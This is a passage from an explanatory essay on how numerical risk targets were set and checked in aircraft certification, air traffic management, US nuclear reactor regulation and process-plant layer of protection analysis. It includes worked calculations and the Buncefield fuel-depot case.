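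The FAA has nevertheless kept the Concorde values. It replies to such criticism that the numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that the safety achieved in service continues to be acceptable. The second point is strong, given the record. But the FAA attributes that safety to the combination of fail-safe design, qualitative judgement and numerical limits, so we can't tell from the record how much the 10^-9 limit contributed or whether 10^-8 would have worked as well. Tightening the number might also achieve little because, as Koopman notes, failures that nobody anticipated in the design are likely to dominate once calculated probabilities become low enough.

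For a large fleet, the FAA's verbal definition is now stricter than its numerical limit. Over 30 years, 10,000 aircraft would fly 900 million hours, so a failure condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per flight hour would be expected to occur about once. That condition would meet the numerical limit but not the requirement that it not be anticipated to occur during the life of the aircraft type.

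### The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

A failure's probability target depends on its severity class, which can depend on how the analyst expects the pilots to respond. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it in time.

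The severity table limits a major condition to 10^-5 per hour. If Boeing had assumed that pilots might fail to recover, the condition would have been catastrophic, with a limit of 10^-9. Assuming that pilots would recover therefore loosened the limit by a factor of 10,000. It also exempted the design from the ban on catastrophic single failures, which would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor fault sets off such a system once in 100,000 flight hours. If pilots always recover, the design meets the limit for a major condition. If they fail to recover 1% of the time, the fault causes 10^-7 crashes per hour, which is 100 times the catastrophic limit. British regulators had allowed that rate for all of an aircraft's systems together. To keep crashes to 10^-9 per hour, pilots could fail to recover in at most one of every 10,000 cases.

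The standard analysis doesn't include this calculation, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If the warning signs are recognisable and the required actions don't create an excessive workload, an analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly, which in effect sets the probability of crew error to zero. Leaving out an uncertain number can therefore give a more optimistic result than including a poor estimate.

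The FAA's 2024 guidance emphasises the evidence for such assumptions. Manufacturers should verify that the aircraft provides the expected warnings, and that crews will recognise them and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time. They should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what happens if the crew responds wrongly or not at all. In complex situations they may need simulator or flight tests. The revised guidance also implements Congress's instruction, in a 2020 law on aircraft certification, that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times to them. These measures make manufacturers less likely to misclassify a failure's severity, but the probability limit still changes by a factor of 100 at each boundary between classes.

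MCAS also responded to the false reading as its designers had programmed it to. Aviation relies on disciplined development and checking to prevent such design errors, and does not assign them a failure rate.

### Air traffic control: targets that follow the traffic

Air traffic control has a numerical limit that tightens as traffic grows. But according to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, most international standards for air traffic services come from expert judgement and have improved with experience. The main exceptions are landing requirements and the minimum distances between aircraft that come from models of collision risk.

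Concern about growing air traffic encouraged a more numerical approach. The Flight Safety Foundation (1998) reported a forecast that rising traffic would lead to a major accident every three days by about 2005 if accident rates did not improve. European governments later adopted the objective that accidents caused by air traffic management should not increase in number, however much traffic grew.

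EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) sets out the calculation that follows from that objective. A country finds its yearly number of accidents to which air traffic management directly contributed, then divides that number by its forecast flight hours for 2015. The result is a target level of safety, the highest tolerable accident rate per flight hour or per flight. This is H / E from the general formula, so doubling the forecast flight hours halves the target.

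For Europe as a whole, EUROCONTROL used accidents from 1988 to 1999, attributed 2% of them directly to air traffic management, and obtained a target of 1.55 × 10^-8 per flight hour. A country whose own calculation gives a looser target must use the European figure. For a country with no recorded accidents, the formula gives a target of zero, which no system can meet. EUROCONTROL suggests that such a country search international databases and, if it finds nothing there either, adopt the European figure. A country that has had accidents, but none involving air traffic management, can use the 2% or ask an expert group to choose another percentage.

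EUROCONTROL's later draft guide applies the idea to particular kinds of accident, such as controlled flight into terrain, in which an aircraft that is still under control hits the ground, water or an obstacle. Large Western-built jets had 34 fatal accidents of this kind in 207.4 million flights between 1990 and 2002, or 1.6 × 10^-7 per flight. EUROCONTROL multiplies this rate by 0.51 for the improvement it estimates up to 2004, and by 0.72 because Europe had fewer such accidents than its share of flights would suggest, which gives 6 × 10^-8. It then multiplies by 0.55 to keep the number of accidents from rising over the 11 years to 2015 if traffic grows 5.3% a year, the highest forecast. The rounded target is 3 × 10^-8 per flight.

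This derivation uses far more data than the Concorde one, but some of its inputs are still weak. The factor of 0.51 assumes that these accidents were declining by 8% a year, although EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the trend was not statistically significant. There is even less data on other kinds of accident, with three mid-air collisions and no fatal taxiway collisions in the period. Because there were no fatal taxiway collisions to count, EUROCONTROL used a risk model to estimate the equivalent of 0.7. When one accident has been recorded, the 90% confidence range runs from a twentieth of the estimated rate to five times that rate.

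When EUROCONTROL added up the air traffic contributions from this method, it got 2.5 × 10^-8 per flight hour, 1.6 times the official figure. It called this good agreement, given the uncertainties. The two methods share a premise and some assumptions, so their agreement is limited support for either number.

In the draft, EUROCONTROL also criticises its own practice of reducing every target at the same rate. On a precision approach, a signal guides the aircraft down the correct slope to the runway. Non-precision approaches lack this guidance, and EUROCONTROL estimated that in Europe in 2004 the risk of flying into terrain during the final approach was nearly 60 times higher on them. Equal cuts would require further improvement in precision approaches, where the risk is already small. EUROCONTROL suggests that equipping more runways for precision approaches might be more effective.

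Engineers still have to divide an overall target for air traffic control among hazards before they can use it. The slides *Multi-ANSP Safety Assessment* describe a later scheme that started from worldwide accidents between 2000 and 2009 and allowed for 16% traffic growth between 2007 and 2018. To divide the target, its designers assumed that each air traffic unit has 100 hazards, the same round number that the British regulators had assumed for an aircraft. They then added a tolerable band, a factor of ten wide, around the resulting limits.

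## How were nuclear safety goals derived?

British regulators based their limit for Concorde on past airliner accidents. US officials who wanted a limit for nuclear reactors in the early 1970s had few accidents to count and at first no way to calculate the risk. The first method for calculating the risk of a standard American power reactor dates to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. Before then, regulators put an upper bound on the harm to the public by imagining certain severe accidents and making pessimistic assumptions about them.

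### One in a million, for two different accidents

In 1973 staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (10^-6 per reactor-year), where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. They counted an accident as serious if it exposed people to more radiation than the rules on reactor sites allowed, which was 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, proposed 10^-6 to Congress as an interim limit, but for an accident about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

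The 1976 proposal kept the number from 1973 but applied it to a worse accident, which made the limit looser. If ten accidents exceed the site limits for every one that does as much harm as an air crash, the 1976 version allows ten times as many breaches of the site limits as the 1973 version. The NRC's history gives no calculation for either proposal.

### Deaths from coal

In 1979 part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two official inquiries urged the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. In 1980 the ACRS proposed trial goals that limited damage to the fuel, the risk to the most exposed neighbours and the number of deaths across society. For each limit it gave two numbers, a ceiling that no plant should exceed and a stricter goal.

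To limit deaths across society, the committee compared nuclear power with coal. It used an estimate that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a 1,000-megawatt station at full power generates in about 14 months. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed deaths from cancer and a goal of fewer than two. The ceiling equalled the lowest estimate for coal, and the goal was between 5 and 100 times lower than coal's estimated death toll. The committee set the limits for early deaths five times lower, with a ceiling of 2 and a goal of 0.4.

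Like Starr's earlier comparison with conventional power stations, this one assumes that the existing deaths are acceptable. The limit also depends on the alternative chosen, and would have been stricter if the committee had compared reactors with a cleaner source of electricity.

The committee gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2, its risk-aversion coefficient. One accident with 100 early deaths therefore counts as 100^1.2, or about 251, equivalent deaths, while 100 accidents with one death each count as 100. This gives large accidents less extra weight than the 1.5 in Farmer's curve.

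### Three arguments for 10^-4

The trial goals also included one for large-scale melting of the fuel, 10^-4 per reactor-year. This is 100 times looser than the earlier 10^-6, but a melted core need not harm the public if the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, holds. The committee chose 10^-4 partly because it doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that melting was much rarer, given sabotage, earthquakes and combinations of failures. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a melted core causes a large release of radioactivity.

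The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, chose 10^-4 per reactor-year because it wanted an accident like Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across the expected population of reactors. This aim sets H in the general formula, with E measured in reactor-years. At 10^-4 per reactor-year, 250 reactors would have one such accident every 40 years on average, and 100 reactors would have one a century. The limit therefore fits the forum's aim for a fleet of a few hundred reactors. The United States has never had many more than 100, so the limit is stricter than it needed to be to meet that aim.

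General Atomic, a reactor manufacturer, started from the projected lifetime of the whole US nuclear programme. It proposed that events with at least an even chance of happening in that time, which it took to be those with a frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year or higher, should cause no identifiable injury to the public. Events between 10^-4 and 10^-5 per reactor-year had a 50% to 90% chance of never happening during the programme, and those below 10^-6 were 99% certain not to happen.

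These percentages imply a size for the programme. If an event has a rate f per reactor-year, the probability that it never happens in N reactor-years is e^(−fN). That probability is 50% at a rate of 10^-4 if N is about 6,900, 90% at 10^-5 if N is about 10,500, and 99% at 10^-6 if N is about 10,000. General Atomic's boundaries roughly fit a programme of 10,000 reactor-years, such as 250 reactors operating for 40 years.

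The three proposals all used 10^-4 but did not apply it to the same thing. The ACRS and the forum applied it to damage inside the reactor, while General Atomic applied it to accidents according to their effects on the public. General Atomic also offered two versions of its limit on societal risk, which allowed 100 and 0.1 eventual cancer deaths at a frequency of 10^-4.

### The 0.1% rule

The NRC's commissioners proposed their own goals in 1982, revised them for a trial period in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986. The main goals are stated in words, not numbers. The first is that nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that its risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

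The Commission added two quantitative health objectives to determine whether plants meet these goals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

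White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, a paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, turns these percentages into numbers. The NRC has traditionally assumed that accidents kill 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and that cancer kills 2 in 1,000. The objectives are therefore:

0.001 × 5 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-7 prompt deaths per person per year

0.001 × 2 × 10^-3 = 2 × 10^-6 cancer deaths per person per year

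The death rates come from statistics, but the Commission chose the 0.1% by judgment. It considered 0.1% low enough that people living or working nearby "would have no special concern due to the plant's proximity". The NRC's history cites no survey to support this prediction about how people would feel. The same reasoning could have supported 0.05% or 0.5%, and the Commission also said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

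Setting each limit at 0.1% of an existing risk has some odd effects. By 2022 the US accidental death rate had risen to 6.8 × 10^-4 per year, largely because of drug overdoses. Using that rate would raise the limit on prompt deaths to 6.8 × 10^-7, so an overdose epidemic would allow reactors to be more dangerous. White doubts that overdoses belong in the comparison. The cancer death rate had fallen to 1.4 × 10^-3, which would lower the limit on cancer deaths from 2 × 10^-6 to 1.4 × 10^-6. Cancer death rates also differ between groups. The rate for Asian and Pacific Islander Americans was 9.15 × 10^-4, so for them a risk of 2 × 10^-6 is about 0.22% of the existing risk.

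Neither objective limits the total number of deaths, because both limit individual risk, as the ACRS pointed out about the cancer objective in 1985.

### Sabotage and contaminated land

The 1983 policy excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because the Commission saw no basis for measuring their risk. The Commission said it would do everything necessary to keep these risks very low. An attacker chooses a target and looks for weaknesses in its defences, so past attacks might not give a stable rate even if there were enough to count. Leaving sabotage out was better than inventing a number for it, but it means a plant can meet every numerical goal and still have an additional risk of unknown size. The ACRS had named sabotage as one reason to doubt claims of melt frequencies far below 10^-4, and the exclusion allowed analysts to calculate such frequencies without including sabotage.

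The health objectives also cover only deaths. NRC staff noted in 1997 that contaminated land had been a major harm from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In 2000 they nevertheless advised against a numerical goal for land contamination, because predictions of severe accidents' consequences were too uncertain. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Commission reconsidered the question and decided that economic damage should not have the same regulatory standing as public health and safety.

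### Calculating accidents that have never happened

Analysts compare a plant with these limits using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates the frequency of an accident from the probabilities of the events that must combine to cause it. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and operators fail to restore power soon enough one time in ten. The core then overheats at a rate of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10^-6 per year. Analysts repeat this calculation for every sequence of failures they can identify and add up the results.

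Analysts can use operating records to estimate how often power cuts and generator failures occur, but not what happens after a core melts. In 1986 the Commission acknowledged that a lack of experience with severe accidents left several things uncertain, including how melting progresses and how well the containment would withstand it. Analysts fill such gaps with expert judgment, and a later NRC study of US plants included formal procedures for obtaining it. In such procedures, specialists typically estimate a range of values and their probabilities, and the analysts then combine these estimates.

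How the estimates are combined can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose three experts put the chance that a containment fails after a core melt at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Their average is 0.037, and the most pessimistic expert contributes 90% of it. If core melts occur at a rate of 10^-4 per year, the average implies 3.7 × 10^-6 large releases per year, while the middle estimate implies 10^-6. The Commission chose averages, which partly account for uncertainty because a small chance of a high value raises the result.

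Averaging can't account for a failure that nobody asked the experts about. NRC analysts reported that experience after the 1975 study drew attention to leaking seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water, and to single causes that disable several systems at once. It also revealed new ways to recover before the core is damaged, so not all the omissions made the earlier results too optimistic. Another gap was how well people ran the plant. In 1990 all the commissioners agreed that good operation was vital to safety, but they recognised that analysts could not quantify it as they did the other objectives.

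### From health objectives to reactor limits

The two health objectives correspond to two limits that engineers can apply to the reactor itself. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that severely damage the fuel. Large early release frequency counts only those that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate effectively. White presents the calculation NRC staff made in NUREG-1860, a study of rules for future plants, using data from the PRA of a single plant, Surry in Virginia.

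For prompt deaths, the staff assumed that all the risk comes from one worst-case accident, in which the containment fails early and the neighbours are still at home. In Surry's PRA, each neighbour had a 3% chance of dying in such an accident. For cancer deaths, the staff assumed a large release after the evacuation, with a 0.4% chance that it would eventually kill a given person. They also assumed that every core-damage accident leads to such a release, as if the containment always failed.

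| Step | Prompt deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Existing risk per person per year | 5 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-3 |
| Share allowed to the plant | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Health objective | 5 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| Chance that the assumed release kills a given person | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Highest frequency that meets the objective | 1.7 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| Working limit after rounding down | 10^-5 for large early releases | 10^-4 for core damage |

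The assumptions make both limits stricter than the health objectives would require at Surry. The 0.004 came from a release that contributed only about 0.2% of the plant's calculated cancer risk. The plant's calculated risks of prompt death add up to about 1.6 × 10^-8 per year, one-thirtieth of the objective. Another plant's data would give different limits.

The ACRS proposed the core-damage limit of 10^-4 in 1980, six years before the Commission adopted the health objectives, so the limit did not originate in this calculation. The calculation gives 5 × 10^-4, which the staff rounded down by a factor of five to the 10^-4 already in use. Like Lloyd and Tye's argument about the life of an aircraft fleet, the calculation is a check on an existing number. It suggests that 10^-4 is strict enough to protect a plant's neighbours from cancer, at least on Surry's data.

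### Why the core-damage limit survived

The 1982 and 1983 versions of the policy included 10^-4 as a limit on core melts, but the 1986 statement omitted it. The NRC's history gives no reason. The 1983 version had already ranked the figure below the health objectives and warned that new knowledge might require a revision. In place of the limit, the Commission promised to seek reasonable assurance that no severe core-damage accident would occur at a US plant. It noted that such accidents can erode public confidence and destabilise the industry, apart from their effects on health.

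Regulators kept using 10^-4 because it was practical. According to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, calculating the health objectives is more complex and takes more resources than calculating core damage and large early releases. Whether a core melts depends on the plant, while the number of deaths also depends on the weather, the population and the evacuation. In 1990 the Commission called 10^-4 a very useful benchmark for judging its rules on accident prevention. Under draft guidance from 1997, plants with a core damage frequency above 10^-4 were expected to propose only changes that would not raise it.

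The 1986 statement also revived 10^-6 per reactor-year, this time as a guideline for a "large release", which it did not define. Staff tried for years to define the term. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. The limit of 10^-5 for large early releases is easier to reconcile with the core-damage limit of 10^-4, because it allows the containment to fail in one core-damage accident out of ten (10^-4 × 0.1 = 10^-5). A limit of 10^-6 would allow the containment to fail in only one out of 100.

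None of these figures became a licensing requirement, because the Commission considered the calculations too uncertain. For new designs, manufacturers and utilities adopted a stricter core-damage goal of 10^-5, which the Commission applauded but declined to impose. In 2001 it also declined to add the working limits to its policy statement, which has not changed since 1986.

### The accident record

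A rate of 10^-4 per reactor-year means one core-damage accident in every 10,000 reactor-years, on average. The world's nuclear power stations have run for about 20,000 reactor-years so far, so the expected number is two. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They damaged five reactors, because three melted down at Fukushima. The actual rate is 1.5 × 10^-4 per reactor-year if we count accidents and 2.5 × 10^-4 if we count reactors. Including smaller accidents at early plants would raise both rates.

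The accident record may mean that reactors are more dangerous than the calculations suggest. It is especially hard to reconcile with very low estimates. If the world's reactors had averaged 10^-5 accidents per reactor-year, the industry's goal for new designs, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 1 in 900. A simple count by reactor-year also has a weakness, because it treats reactors as independent, whereas one tsunami disabled several at Fukushima.

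The three accidents can also be read as too few to show that 10^-4 was exceeded, and as weak evidence about present US plants. When two accidents are expected, there is a 32% chance of three or more. White describes Chernobyl as poorly designed, operated and regulated, and Three Mile Island happened before the goals existed. The United States has not had another such accident at a power station since 1979, but this is weak evidence too. With about 100 reactors, those 47 years amount to roughly 4,700 reactor-years, and a fleet at exactly 10^-4 would have a 63% chance of no accidents in that time.

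The record thus counts against 10^-5 as a historical world average, but it can't distinguish well between rates slightly above and slightly below 10^-4. At the old guideline of 10^-6 per reactor-year, the expected number of large releases in 20,000 reactor-years would be 0.02. Chernobyl alone brings the actual number to 50 times that. Whether Fukushima also counts depends on the definition of a large release, which the NRC never settled.

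### The choice of risk measure in Part 53

The working limits came from a large water-cooled reactor, and they fit other designs badly. White gives the example of a microreactor with a thermal power of 5 megawatts, compared with Surry's 2,441. If the harm from a release shrank in proportion to power, repeating the cancer calculation would allow core damage once every four years. The cancer objective would then hardly restrict accidents, while a limit of 10^-4 would be far stricter than that objective requires.

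In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of advanced reactor. The staff's 2023 draft would have made the health objectives a licensing requirement for the first time. All four commissioners opposed this, mostly because they thought it too inflexible. In March 2024 the Commission told the staff to require a "comprehensive plant risk metric" instead.

The NRC announced the final rule, Part 53 of its regulations, on 25 March 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) says the health objectives are one acceptable approach and core damage and large early release frequencies are another possibility. But it adds that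 "core damage" may have no meaningful definition for some reactor types, such as molten-salt reactors. The rule does set fixed limits for the accidents a plant's design must withstand. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports a dose limit of 25 rem at specified boundaries around the plant, the same whole-body dose that defined a serious accident in 1973.

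One commenter asked the NRC to specify acceptable risk numbers. Another warned that the rule's subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that the rule was clear enough, and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. The rule's flexibility makes sense for reactors as different as Surry and a microreactor, but the company that has to meet the target now also proposes it. PRA will also matter more. According to K&L Gates' *What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026), it largely complements the older licensing rules but is central to safety classification, emergency planning and security planning under Part 53.

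In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, which describes methods its staff would accept for developing these measures. The NRC invited comments on the draft until 21 September.

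## How does process safety calculate the risk reduction a plant needs?

A nuclear PRA adds up the frequencies of all the accident sequences analysts can identify. Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots often use a simpler method, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which takes one accident scenario at a time. The analyst estimates how often something starts the accident, multiplies that frequency by the probability that each existing safeguard fails to stop it, and compares the result with the frequency the company will tolerate. If the result is too high, the gap determines how reliable an extra safeguard must be.

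Suppose that a pressure vessel starts to overfill 0.3 times a year, and that its relief system, which should carry the excess away safely, fails 1 time in 100. With no other protection, the accident happens 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 times a year, or about once in 330 years. If the company tolerates 10^-5 a year, the gap is

0.003 / 10^-5 = 300

This is the required risk reduction factor. The company needs another safety function, such as a sensor that automatically closes the inlet valve, and that function may fail at most once in about 300 demands. In general,

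R = f × p1 × p2 × … / F

where f is the yearly frequency of the initiating event, p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities that the existing layers fail, F is the tolerable frequency and R is the required risk reduction factor. The highest permitted probability of failure on demand is 1/R.

A spill doesn't always kill someone, because it may not catch fire or there may be nobody nearby. Analysts allow for this by multiplying f by further probabilities, which they call conditional modifiers. If the company's limit applied only to fires, and half of all spills caught fire, the required factor would fall from 300 to 150.

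### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of failure probabilities. The last column of the table is the inverse of the second.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 100 to 1,000 |
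| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The vessel's risk reduction factor of 300 falls within SIL 2. But a function that fails once in 100 demands is also at the edge of SIL 2, and with that function the accident would happen three times as often as the target allows. The specification therefore needs to include the factor of 300 as well as the SIL.

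The per-demand scale is for functions that act no more than once a year, and the hourly scale is for those that act more often or continuously. The two scales differ by a factor of 10^4 because a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* uses this rounding to explain SIL 2. A function that fails on 1 demand in 100 and faces one demand a year lets through one accident in 100 years. A function that must work continuously and fails dangerously 10^-6 times an hour also causes about one accident in 100 years. The scales therefore agree at one demand a year. A function needed less often, like the cable car's emergency brake, lets through fewer accidents, so two functions at the same level can leave very different risks.

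It is less clear how the standard's drafters chose the bands. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational health and safety, shows that an early version of the standard, then numbered IEC 1508, already defined the levels by target failure measures. Redmill complains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that safety standards derive SILs in different ways and that none explains the concept satisfactorily. Every band is a factor of ten wide, so the drafters probably chose the boundaries for convenience rather than calculating them from accident data.

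The boundary where SIL 1 begins, 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, does have a practical use. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system has a lower dangerous failure rate than this unless the company designs and manages it according to the standard. Each level also requires measures against design errors, which the failure rates don't cover.

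### What counts as a protection layer

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. In 2009, a joint group of industry, trade unions and regulators published guidance on layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for such sites in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. Under this guidance, an analyst may count a safeguard as a protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

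An effective layer can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time to prevent the accident by itself. A high-level alarm does not qualify without an operator who responds to it and a valve or pump that stops the flow. An independent layer shares no sensor, operator or valve with another layer or with the initiating event, although the guidance allows limited sharing if a detailed analysis justifies it. The company must be able to test an auditable layer regularly and check that its performance hasn't declined.

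The calculation depends most on the layers failing independently, because it multiplies their failure probabilities. Suppose the vessel's new safety function meets its target of one failure in 300 demands, but one in ten of the relief system's failures comes from a blocked pipe that also disables the new function. The blockage then disables both layers on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands. With 0.3 demands a year, that causes 3 × 10^-4 accidents a year, 30 times the tolerable frequency. Making the rest of the new function ten times more reliable would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the blockage.

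People can also share a cause of failure. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe a study in which a second operator checked a tank reading by measuring the level by hand. The analyst gave each operator a 0.001 chance of error and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But people who work together may share the same habits or rely on each other's judgement. According to the guidance, a second check may not reduce the chance of error at all, which would leave it at 0.001, a thousand times the analyst's figure.

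*Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the accident by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes two forms of level control on the tank at Buncefield. Employees used a gauge to monitor filling, and an independent switch should have stopped the flow automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch did not work.

The two devices were separate, but the same organisation maintained both. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) reports that staff had stopped logging the regular faults and that tanks had run for months without working switches. Nobody really understood how the switch worked, because it was a new type that had recently replaced the old one. According to UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, investigators recommended after the accident an automatic overfill system physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. This separation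 prevents one broken component from disabling both safeguards, but poor maintenance can still disable both.

### Where the tolerable frequency comes from

Each company chooses its own tolerable frequency, and many British fuel companies have based theirs on HSE's tolerability limits. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* suggests frequencies below which a single scenario is broadly acceptable. These are 10^-5 a year for an accident that kills one person, 10^-6 for 2 to 10 people, and 10^-7 for 11 to 50.

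The 10^-5 in the vessel example therefore suits an accident that kills one person. If the same accident would kill 20, the tolerable frequency would be 10^-7 and the required risk reduction factor would rise from 300 to 30,000, so the safety function would have to meet SIL 4 instead of SIL 2. The Buncefield explosion led to a similar change in the number of deaths analysts assume. Before it, according to the guidance, they might well have assumed that an overflowing petrol tank would kill at most one person on the site. Under the current guidance, they should assume that an explosion would kill everyone within 250 metres of the tank who is not in a building designed to withstand it.

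A limit on individual risk covers everything on the site that could kill a given person, so a single scenario can use only part of it. Suppose a company sets 10^-4 a year as the highest risk of death for any worker, and ten scenarios could kill the most exposed worker. If the scenarios share the limit equally, each may contribute 10^-5 a year to that worker's risk. If the worker is in the danger area only a tenth of the time, each accident may happen 10^-4 times a year. But once the analyst has used the worker's absence to raise the allowed accident frequency, using it again as a conditional modifier would count it twice.

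One real study, of a company that regulators identify only as Company B, set a target of 6 × 10^-7 a year for the overfill of one petrol tank. The company had reduced its limit by a factor of ten to allow for the other risks that a person faces. It then took 60% of the result because that tank received 60% of the imported petrol. These steps imply a starting figure of 10^-5:

10^-5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 × 10^-7 per year

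Company D multiplied the frequency of one type of overfill by 1/9, because any one of nine tanks might be affected, but mistakenly applied its full risk target to each tank. If every tank just met the target, this type of overfill would happen nine times as often across the site as the target allows.

### Fifteen studies of fuel-tank overfill

The studies by companies B and D were among 15 that HSE collected from British fuel depots after Buncefield. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven of the studies in detail and tabulated all 15, showing how far the estimates diverged. They worked for HSE's laboratory and accepted the companies' descriptions of their sites as given.

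| Estimate | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 11.8 | 50,000 |
| All conditional modifiers multiplied together | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 0.068 | 170 |
| Probability that all protection layers fail | 0.001 | 0.19 | 190 |
| Harmful accidents per year with no protection layers | 2.1 × 10^-7 | 0.038 | 180,000 |

(The second row corrects an obvious misprint, a probability of 10 that should be 1.)

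Some of this variation reflects real differences between the sites. Most of the tanks held petrol, but others held kerosene or ethanol, and some sites received far more deliveries than others. However, deliveries explain little of the gap between the lowest and highest estimated numbers of initiating events. The lowest estimate comes from Company A, which received 14 ethanol shipments a year, and the highest from Company B, which filled its petrol tank 192 times a year. Per delivery, Company B's estimate is still about 3,600 times higher than Company A's.

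The two companies even gave different probabilities for a simple mistake, misjudging how much room is left in the tank. Company A assumed that an outside contractor would mismeasure the level once in 1,000 deliveries and that its own operator would miss the error once in 1,000 times, which gives one in a million. Company B used a formal method for estimating human error and got 0.048, or about one in 21. Part of the difference arises because Company A included the operator's check in its initiating event. Even so, Company B's figure is 48 times Company A's figure for the first error alone. Chambers and colleagues thought Company A's frequencies were too low and Company B's were possibly too high.

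Many analysts had copied figures from IEC 61511 without showing that they suited the site. For example, they often assumed that a tank gauge would fail dangerously 10^-5 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. This is the lowest rate that the standard lets analysts assume for an ordinary control system, not a measured one. DNV GL's *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (2016) reports 14 tank-gauging faults at Buncefield in three months, about 640 times the assumed rate. The comparison is rough, because staff might notice a stuck gauge before the tank overflowed, but it shows how misleading a generic figure can be for a badly maintained device.

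Some analysts also counted the same safeguard twice, citing low staffing first as a reason nobody would be near the explosion and then as a reason nobody would die. Many failed to show that their protection layers were independent, and several did not make clear what their risk limit covered. Two of the seven studies applied the same limit of 10^-6 to environmental, financial and safety risks, which treats a death and a financial loss as equally tolerable. Only one of the 15 tested how much its result would change if an input were wrong.

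Company B's study shows how much that can matter. Its consultant estimated that the explosion would happen 3.79 × 10^-4 times a year with one alarm system in place, and concluded that the company needed a new SIL 2 system. Chambers and colleagues substituted values they considered more realistic and got 8 × 10^-3 a year, which called for SIL 3. Both calculations used a limit of 10^-6 a year. With the company's stated target of 6 × 10^-7, the second result would have meant reducing the risk by a factor of about 13,000, which requires SIL 4. The reviewers still settled on "at least" SIL 2, partly because the company might have overestimated human error.

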